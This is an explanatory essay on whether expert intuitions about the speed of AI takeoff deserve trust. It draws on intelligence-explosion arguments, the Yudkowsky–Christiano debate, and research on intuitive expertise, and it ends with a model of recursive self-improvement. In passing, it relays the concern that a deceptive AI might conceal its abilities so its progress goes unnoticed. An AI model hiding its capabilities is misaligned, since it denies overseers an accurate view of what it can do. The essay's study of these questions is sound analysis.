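# When intuitions about the speed of AI takeoff count as expertise

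## AI takeoff and the disagreement over its speed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop in July 2025, reports that leading AI companies now use their own best models to help build better ones. This has made takeoff, a decades-old idea, a practical concern. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building new models, each generation could help produce the next one sooner.

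People who have thought about AI takeoff for years disagree widely about its speed. Some expect AI to race past human ability in weeks or months, others expect this to take years, and others expect it to stall on obstacles that more intelligence cannot remove. Much of the disagreement rests on intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without conscious reasoning. These judgements may reflect real skill or only feel as if they do.

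### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes the key passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

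Two current terms come from Good's argument. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Good inferred the second directly from the first, but that inference needs support, because a machine that is better than any human at designing machines may still find each further improvement harder than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

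The premise could fail if the gain from an AI's work on improving itself grows only with the logarithm of that work, as it might if good ideas were exponentially rare. For example, 1,000 units of work would yield a gain of about 6.908 units (using the natural logarithm). If the AI adds that gain to its effort and tries again, the gain rises only to about 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. Yudkowsky calls this outcome, in which self-improvement occurs but levels off almost at once, an "intelligence fizzle".

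Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between a fizzle and an explosion with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron may split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, but the example brings out two separate unknowns about AI. One is how much research ability a system gains from the research ability it applies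 to improving itself. The other is how long each round of improvement takes, which depends on delays such as building new chip factories.

Recent versions of Good's argument start from a less capable machine, which has to be good at AI research but need not already surpass people at everything. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider systems that automate the whole cycle of AI development, from formulating research questions to testing new models. They argue that such systems could set off a runaway feedback loop in software alone, without additional computer chips.

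### Three questions about speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI that substantially exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of improving it. Effort should rise sharply once the AI itself supplies most of it. It is harder to predict whether the difficulty also rises. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

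Takeoff speed is the pace of AI progress after AI matches human researchers. It is easy to confuse with arrival, which is when AI will reach that point, and with diffusion, which is how fast the outside world changes once very capable systems exist. A person can hold any combination of views on the three. For example, someone might expect AI to match researchers within two years and then improve slowly, or to take much longer and then improve extremely fast.

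Some apparent disputes disappear once it is clear that the two sides are answering different questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists typically forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Factories in the United States, for example, began to use electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT spread much faster, reaching 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory.

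The gap between takeoff and diffusion also depends on what kind of AI automates AI research. Toner and colleagues describe two possible obstacles that participants in their workshop disagreed about. The first is that an AI system may need large amounts of data to do an unfamiliar job well, and companies that have automated their own research may hold little data about other industries. The second is that many fields advance by trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If both obstacles are serious, AI could improve enormously inside a few companies while outsiders notice little.

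The word "slow" is misleading, and "abrupt" and "gradual" describe the dispute better. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time of world output as about 25 years, or just under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore upend the economy, and in Bostrom's scheme a takeoff that lasts several years counts as moderate.

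### Abrupt, gradual or held back

People who expect an abrupt takeoff think AI could go from about human level to far beyond it before the rest of the world has time to respond. Yudkowsky is the best-known of them, and Alexander puts Yudkowsky's range at a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. They think an AI system could rewrite its own software or gain access to far more hardware, and the improved system would make the next improvement at once. Yudkowsky considers past economic growth a poor guide because the people who invented agriculture or computers could not use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect a clear warning. Even if the underlying progress were smooth, regulators might keep early products off the market and a deceptive AI might conceal its abilities, so the public would see little change until very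 late.

Proponents of a gradual takeoff accept the feedback loop but dispute that it would be sudden. Christiano argues that AI will help a little with improving AI, then become mediocre at it, before it becomes great at it. Companies will use each version, and its effects will be visible before the next major advance. Companies also have strong reasons to look for changes that would make their systems much more useful, so large gains are unlikely to go unnoticed until a single system finds them all. Going from human-level to far superhuman AI would then take years, leaving some time to observe and prepare. The economist Robin Hanson defended an earlier version of this view against Yudkowsky in 2008. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

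Others expect bottlenecks to slow takeoff however much research AI does. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI research is fully automated, because ideas get harder to find or because hardware, data and theoretical insight limit progress. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, explains why automating only part of research may speed it up less than expected. If AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and the other tenth still happens at human speed, research goes ten times as fast, and improving the automated part further cannot make it any faster. Toner and colleagues add that the human part might keep growing, as researchers find that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress might still be rapid in that case, but people would remain central to it. The usual reply is that very capable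 systems would find ways around these obstacles or automate the remaining work too.

### Why intuition enters

No AI takeoff has finished, so nobody can check a forecast against one. People use analogies instead, and the analogies conflict. AI may resemble the Industrial Revolution, which took decades, or the atomic bomb, which went very suddenly from impossible to capable of destroying a city. Alexander uses an old name for this exchange of analogies, "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Forecasters have to choose the class themselves, because the history of technology doesn't determine which one is right.

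Formal models still require judgement, but about their inputs rather than directly about takeoff speed. The researcher Tom Davidson built an influential model of how AI that speeds up AI research would affect takeoff. Its results depend heavily on how much of that research AI can automate and how soon. Sarma and colleagues note that these inputs are highly uncertain. Modellers who have no measurements of them must rely on judgement to estimate them.

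New data may not settle the disagreement either. Participants in the July 2025 workshop fell roughly into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues found that each group could reconcile its view with evidence that seemed to count against it. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict quick improvement. Likewise, when AI automated another set of research tasks, one group saw momentum, while the other suspected that the easy tasks had simply been automated first.

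Forecasters can disagree about how much AI progress will accelerate even when they assume some of the same facts. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of such an acceleration. (A superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years.) Respondents also considered a hypothetical future in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Disagreement over whether the panel would reach that conclusion cannot explain the difference, because both groups were assuming that it had.

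That leaves people's sense of what is plausible, which depends on their experience. An engineer who has seen many training runs fail for mundane reasons may find an intelligence explosion within a month absurd. Someone who has spent years studying feedback loops may find it just as absurd that AI would reach human level and then stay there for a decade.

### Four kinds of expert

Machine learning engineers build and train AI systems. They write code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, look for ways to save computing power, and collect or generate training data. Toner and colleagues distinguish them from research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas to test with limited computing time. The two jobs overlap at most leading companies, and the broad sense of "machine learning engineer" covers both. Through this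 work, they learn what it takes to make the next system better than the last.

Theorists such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Davidson work mainly with arguments. They read, write, build mathematical models of growth and debate which historical cases resemble AI. Most of the vocabulary of the takeoff debate comes from theorists.

Inventors are the people who created the methods the field now builds on, including the founders of deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models. They typically propose a new design or training method and test whether it works, often for years while colleagues doubt it. Many later direct laboratories and advise younger researchers. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has proposed an alternative to the design of current language models and argues that those models cannot reach human-level intelligence.

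Almost everyone in the takeoff debate makes predictions, but forecasters do so routinely, on subjects that may have nothing to do with AI, and keep a record of the results. They take a question with a deadline and clear criteria, look for comparable past cases, state a probability and revise it as news comes in. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule measures how close they were.

One person may do several of these kinds of work. Dario Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on how language models improve with more computing power, runs the AI company Anthropic, and publishes predictions about when powerful AI will arrive. Good worked on early computer design and the theory of the intelligence explosion. In a passage on the website organism.earth, he also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

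## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Engineers, theorists, inventors and forecasters all bring years of experience to the question of takeoff. Experience gives some professionals very accurate intuitions but gives others little except confidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals, such as firefighters, whose intuition was often excellent. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expecting to disagree on many points, and found that they mostly agreed.

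### Intuition as recognition

Research on expert intuition began with chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that masters considered fewer moves than novices but almost immediately found a handful of very good ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. Masters did better than novices when the position came from a real game, but lost their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They had learned to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that occur in actual play.

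Simon based a definition of intuition on this work. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. Intuition, in Simon's words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this account, a grandmaster who sees a winning move does the same kind of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither can explain how they do it.

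Klein found the same process in fire commanders. They work under great time pressure and usually considered only one option, fewer than the two Klein's team had expected them to compare. A commander recognised the type of fire, which brought a plausible plan to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. The commander gave the order if the plan worked, tried to fix it if it had a flaw, and turned to another plan only if that failed. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

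Stuart Armstrong, who has reviewed the research on expertise, gives the example of a fire just starting in a laundry chute. An officer who recognises this situation knows at once that there is probably time to put the fire out, that someone must check how far up the shaft it has spread, and that teams with hoses should go to the first and second floors. If smoke then appears under the eaves, the officer recognises that the fire has reached the fourth floor and changes the plan.

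Skilled people may be unable to say what they are recognising. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and developed a training programme based on the signs.

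Being unable to explain an intuition doesn't count against it, so an engineer who finds an intelligence explosion implausible but can't say why might still know something. The nurses deserved trust because the signs were real and they had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein derive two conditions for skilled intuition from Simon's definition. First, the environment must provide cues that are reliably associated with the outcome, because otherwise there is no pattern to recognise. They call this reliability the validity of the environment. Second, the person needs enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn the pattern.

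Burning buildings have fairly high validity, because a structure that is about to collapse probably gives some early sign of it. The stock market has almost none for someone trying to pick winners, because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader's hunch about a share therefore deserves less trust than a fire commander's hunch about a roof, however long each has worked. Roulette has even less validity. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, point out that a roulette player gets fast, accurate feedback after every spin and could practise without limit, but has nothing to learn.

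An environment can be valid and still very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they make money over time because they recognise favourable bets. Great uncertainty about takeoff therefore doesn't by itself rule out skill in predicting its speed. That skill depends on whether anything people can observe beforehand is reliably associated with a faster or slower takeoff.

Good feedback can help experts judge probabilities accurately. Weather forecasters make a forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained 90 percent of the time when meteorologists had forecast a 90 percent chance of rain. The amount of practice needed varies widely. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after relatively few examples, while chess masters typically need about 10,000 hours, although some players have become grandmasters in about 3,000.

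People can work in a field for years without getting useful feedback. Managers see how the people they hire turn out, but rarely learn how the rejected candidates would have done. That makes it hard to tell which qualities in an applicant predict success, even after decades of hiring.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens wicked environments. In one of Hogarth's examples, an early twentieth-century physician seemed to have a gift for spotting hospital patients who were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Because the outcomes kept confirming the hunches, more practice could only have made the physician more confident and infected more people.

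### Confidence without skill

People have intuitions whether or not they have skill. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones.

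Many mistaken intuitions come from answering an easier question than the one at hand. When people hear that a student, Julie, could read fluently at age four, they tend to guess that her university grades are just as impressive, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. They have judged how precocious Julie was and converted that judgment into a grade. Someone judging how fast AI will improve after it matches human researchers could similarly answer based on how impressive the latest model seems.

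Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel alike to the people who have them. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, regardless of its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

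As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After field tests and an interview, he felt he could predict how well each candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly as before that he knew each candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Klein has seen less overconfidence among weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. Clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes seem to teach people where their competence ends. This is a reason to take such people seriously when they decline to answer, but not to trust confident people who have never had that kind of feedback. Kahneman and Klein consider it safer to test an intuition by asking how valid the environment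 was and how much chance the person had to learn it.

### Where simple formulas beat experts

People often do worse than simple formulas in environments that offer real but weak cues. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with statistical predictions based on part of the same information. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, covering outcomes from throat infections and suicide attempts to university grades and job turnover. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the human judges in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

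Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, and none of it came from powerful cues that the experts had missed. A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg illustrates the value of consistency. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, based on the patient's scores on 11 personality test scales. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale, then used those weights to make predictions about new cases. These statistical copies were almost always more accurate than the clinicians.

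One can write a clinician's judgement as

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁ + *e*

where each *x* is a score, each *w* is the weight that the clinician usually gives it, and *e* is whatever the weights leave unexplained. The copy keeps the weights and drops *e*. If *e* had consisted of subtle insight into individual patients, the predictions would have got worse. They got better, so *e* must have been mostly noise.

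However, formulas can't replace expert intuition in predicting takeoff, because building one requires a clear measure of the outcome, fairly stable conditions, and many similar past cases, which takeoff lacks.

### Professions and tasks

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that whether experts become good at a task depends on the nature of the task. He traced a long disagreement about how good experts are to the kinds of expert that researchers had chosen to study. Decision researchers, who tended to be unimpressed by experts, had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who thought better of experts, had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same.

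Shanteau's review of the evidence found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

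| Work where experts tend to do well | Work where experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are judging | Experts disagree about what they are judging |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
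| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| Problems break down into parts | Problems do not break down into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Researchers have since applied this list to predictions about AI. It is best read as a set of tendencies. Fires change by the minute, for example, yet commanders still become skilled at judging them. But Kahneman and Klein regard predictability and feedback as necessary. A field can also move between columns as it matures. Early steelmaking had many of the features in the right-hand column.

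Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the good and the poor performers, because a single profession includes many tasks. Auditors may be expert at checking hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe most professions have it. Financial analysts, for example, can estimate what a company is worth from its earnings, competitors and market growth, but they generally can't predict whether its share price will rise, even though they would use the same knowledge to try.

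Fractionated expertise helps explain why competent people become overconfident. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict and be justifiably confident in them, while feedback on long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. The analyst knows a great deal about the conflict and may not notice that only the short-term judgements rest on skill. An AI researcher who is good at predicting the results of next month's experiments could make the same mistake when forecasting the next decade.

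### Long-range political forecasts

Takeoff forecasts often look years ahead, and Kahneman and Klein thought that long-term political forecasting had almost no validity. They relied on a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, for which he collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts who used many kinds of information and doubted themselves did somewhat better than chance, while those who applied one big idea to everything did worse.

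The comparison with guessing may have been unfair to the experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins relates the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only a few reasonable answers. Nobody could lose points by predicting absurd economic growth, for example, so random guesses looked better than they would in ordinary life. Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts did beat a group of undergraduates, but considers simple extrapolation the proper standard, and the experts fell short of it.

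Kahneman and Klein draw the sweeping conclusion from Tetlock's study that large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast over the long term. They ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how.

Tetlock has since objected to such readings. The 2005 study mainly concerned events one to five years away, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts were futile. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead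 on topics where specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods.

The 2024 evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measures of expertise were crude, and forecasters had little time to think. They also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas takeoff would be rapid and unprecedented. Even so, the result weakens any general claim that nobody can forecast decades ahead. Knowledge seems to improve forecasts on some long-range questions but not others, much as it helps with only some tasks within a profession.

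Long-range forecasts also involve arithmetic that people do badly by feel. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years. Its chance of happening at least once in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Someone who adds the yearly chances will get 100 percent, and someone who averages them will get 1 percent.

### An argument against takeoff intuitions

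Together, these findings suggest that nobody's intuition about the speed of takeoff is expert. The argument has three premises:

1. An intuition deserves weight beyond the reasons given for it only if the person formed it in a valid environment, with an adequate chance to learn.
2. Takeoff offers no such conditions.
3. Skill from nearby work does not carry over to takeoff.

Suppose an experienced engineer and a newcomer give the same argument for a slow takeoff. The argument is equally good whoever makes it, and people can go on debating it. But if the three premises are true, the engineer's sense that takeoff will be slow adds no evidence beyond the reasons given for it, unlike a nurse's sense that a baby is ill. The engineer may still turn out to be right, but only by luck.

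The second premise looks strong for takeoff as a whole, because no takeoff has finished and so nobody has seen which early signs point to a fast one and which to a slow one. The premise is less obviously true of the smaller judgements in a forecast, such as how often a promising research idea works, because some of these concern things that happen in laboratories every week.

Larrick and Feiler support the third premise when they write that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. Skill at escaping checkmate doesn't help anyone detect fraud. Armstrong adds that recognition-primed decisions can't be carried over to very different situations, even ones that look formally similar. But every fire is a little different, and a fire commander's skill would be useless if it didn't extend to new ones. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how closely takeoff resembles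 what a person has already seen.

### Does skill always need these conditions?

There are alternatives to the first premise. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, since few professions have anything like a chess rating. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less had that captain been in command. By this standard, someone the whole field of AI respects might be an expert on takeoff without meeting either condition.

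In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer questions about the subject. They then answered the questions, discussed their differences and answered again. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), but reputation was only weakly related to accuracy. Across the six workshops and two rounds, the correlation between reputation and the size of people's errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

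Nine of the twelve correlations leaned in favour of the respected experts, so reputation may have carried a little information, but groups of 13 to 25 people answering at most ten questions were too small to settle that. The participants were also recalling or estimating facts, not using intuition on the job. In some workshops most of them had never met, so they knew far less about one another than firefighters who have worked together for years.

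That difference supports the first premise. Firefighters can judge a captain well because they have seen how the captain's fires turned out, so their opinion draws on the same feedback that trained the captain. Where nobody sees outcomes, colleagues have to go by credentials, eloquence or consistency. Larrick and Feiler observe that an astrologer can reason coherently and still make predictions unrelated to events. AI researchers can see whether a colleague's methods work, so their respect is good evidence of skill at devising methods, but they haven't seen how anyone's takeoff forecasts turned out.

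The premise's "chance to learn" has to be read broadly, since someone could in principle acquire skill from other people's feedback. Medical students start from thousands of earlier studies, and pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. Larrick and Feiler call the accumulation of such knowledge collective learning. Collective learning changes little in the case of takeoff, since people can learn from a textbook or simulator only what someone has already found out.

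Rare creative intuition is a harder case. A few exceptional people may see something about takeoff that others miss, as the chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed. Kahneman and Klein argue that creative intuitions also come from finding valid patterns in memory, which some people do much better than others. They compare this to a test that asks for a word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone accepts it once they hear it. Similarly, weaker chess players could see that Fischer's or Kasparov's idea was sound once someone led them through it.

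If a brilliant theorist can lead others through an insight about takeoff in this way, the insight deserves weight because of the reasons, which is consistent with the first premise. If others can't follow it, they can't tell it from a mistake that feels equally compelling. Accepting the premise may therefore lead people to disregard an intuition that later proves correct, but to avoid this they would have to trust every confident thinker who claims to see further than others.

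Experts can also notice that a case is abnormal, even if they have never seen one like it. Some physicians are good at sensing that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness, and then begin a deliberate search for the cause. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of genuine expertise, and it meets both of their conditions because the physician has learned from many ordinary cases what an ordinary case looks like. An engineer who has followed hundreds of training runs might likewise be among the first to sense that AI progress has left its usual course, and others would have good reason to listen. But the engineer can't infer from the normal pattern what will replace it. Experts sometimes do worse than novices when circumstances in their field change, so the engineer's next intuition, about how fast AI will now improve, doesn't deserve the same trust.

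## Which parts of a takeoff forecast can be learned from experience

A forecast of takeoff speed depends on several smaller judgements. AI researchers can check some of these within days, but others have no precedent, so the premise that takeoff offers no conditions for learning may be true of only some parts of a forecast.

### Six judgements in one forecast

Someone who predicts that AI will go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within a year has to judge which research ideas work, whether current trends will hold, and how much AI already speeds up research. They also have to judge how quickly improvements get harder to find, whether a chip shortage will slow progress, and what happens once AI does the research better than people. The table gives rough ratings of each judgement against the conditions for skilled intuition.

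| Judgement | Past cases | Delay before feedback | Clarity of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an experiment will work | Hundreds for one researcher, many thousands across the field | Hours or days for small experiments, months for the largest | High |
| Whether a capability trend will continue | Dozens of leading models, but very few changes of trend | Months | Moderate, because measures sometimes disagree |
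| How much AI speeds up research | One episode, still under way at a few companies | Months | Low, because nobody sees the same research done without AI |
| How fast returns to research diminish | A handful of fields | Years | Low, because effort and progress are both hard to measure |
| How far computing power limits progress | No clear case of research labour far outgrowing computing power | Years | Low, because the same records fit opposite answers |
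| What happens above human level | None for AI research | Unknown | None so far |

People learn to predict experiments under conditions close to those in which weather forecasters learn, but no similar conditions exist for predicting AI research above human level. A takeoff forecaster needs all six answers, so skill at predicting experiments can't make up for a bad guess about diminishing returns.

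### Experiments and trends

An engineer with an idea for improving a model can often test it on a small one and learn within days whether it helps. The result is usually a number, and the engineer can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. There also seem to be patterns to learn. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. That would be impossible unless some features of an idea, visible in advance, were correlated with success. The human experts had evidently missed some of those features, despite their practice.

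Feedback gets slower and rarer as experiments get bigger. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a company can run only a few of them. Chan and colleagues add that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. An engineer's sense of what will work is therefore most trustworthy for the kind of experiment they run most often.

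Predicting a capability trend means saying how good the next few models will be. The best-known trend is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a collection. It then fits a curve for each AI system, relating task length to the chance of success. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

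The horizon has grown quickly, and its growth has sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

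These growth rates seem fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Someone who follows the trend can therefore learn how fast horizons are growing, but should be wary of reading much into any single figure, such as a horizon of one working day.

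The harder skill is telling when a trend will change. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024, and from then on the leading score rose by 14 points a year. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected less than half the progress that followed. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

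People disagree about changes in a trend even when they have the data. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for the horizon at the end of 2026 relied on a guess about whether the faster recent pace was a real departure from the long-run one.

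One measure can also show a change that others don't. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. The Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity data had broken from their trend while two capability indices had not. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they turn a longer output into a better answer.

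A forecaster who always predicts that the trend will continue will be right most of the time and may come to feel skilled. But an abrupt takeoff would be a change of trend, and there have been too few of those in the field for anyone to have learned the warning signs.

### A model of self-improvement

Whether progress would speed up once AI does the research depends mostly on how fast returns to research diminish. A simple growth model from economics makes the question precise. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

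growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as software improves. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from a model's training data, which is an easy gain but is available only once.

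With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down as *A* rises. AI companies have kept it up by hiring. For growth to stay constant, the extra labour must exactly offset the extra difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *L* = λ/β = *r*

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort without knowing λ or β separately.

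Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour then rises in proportion to *A*, so *A* can take the place of *L* in the first equation:

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, each improvement in software makes the next one come faster. If *r* is below 1, self-improvement continues but keeps slowing down. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady.

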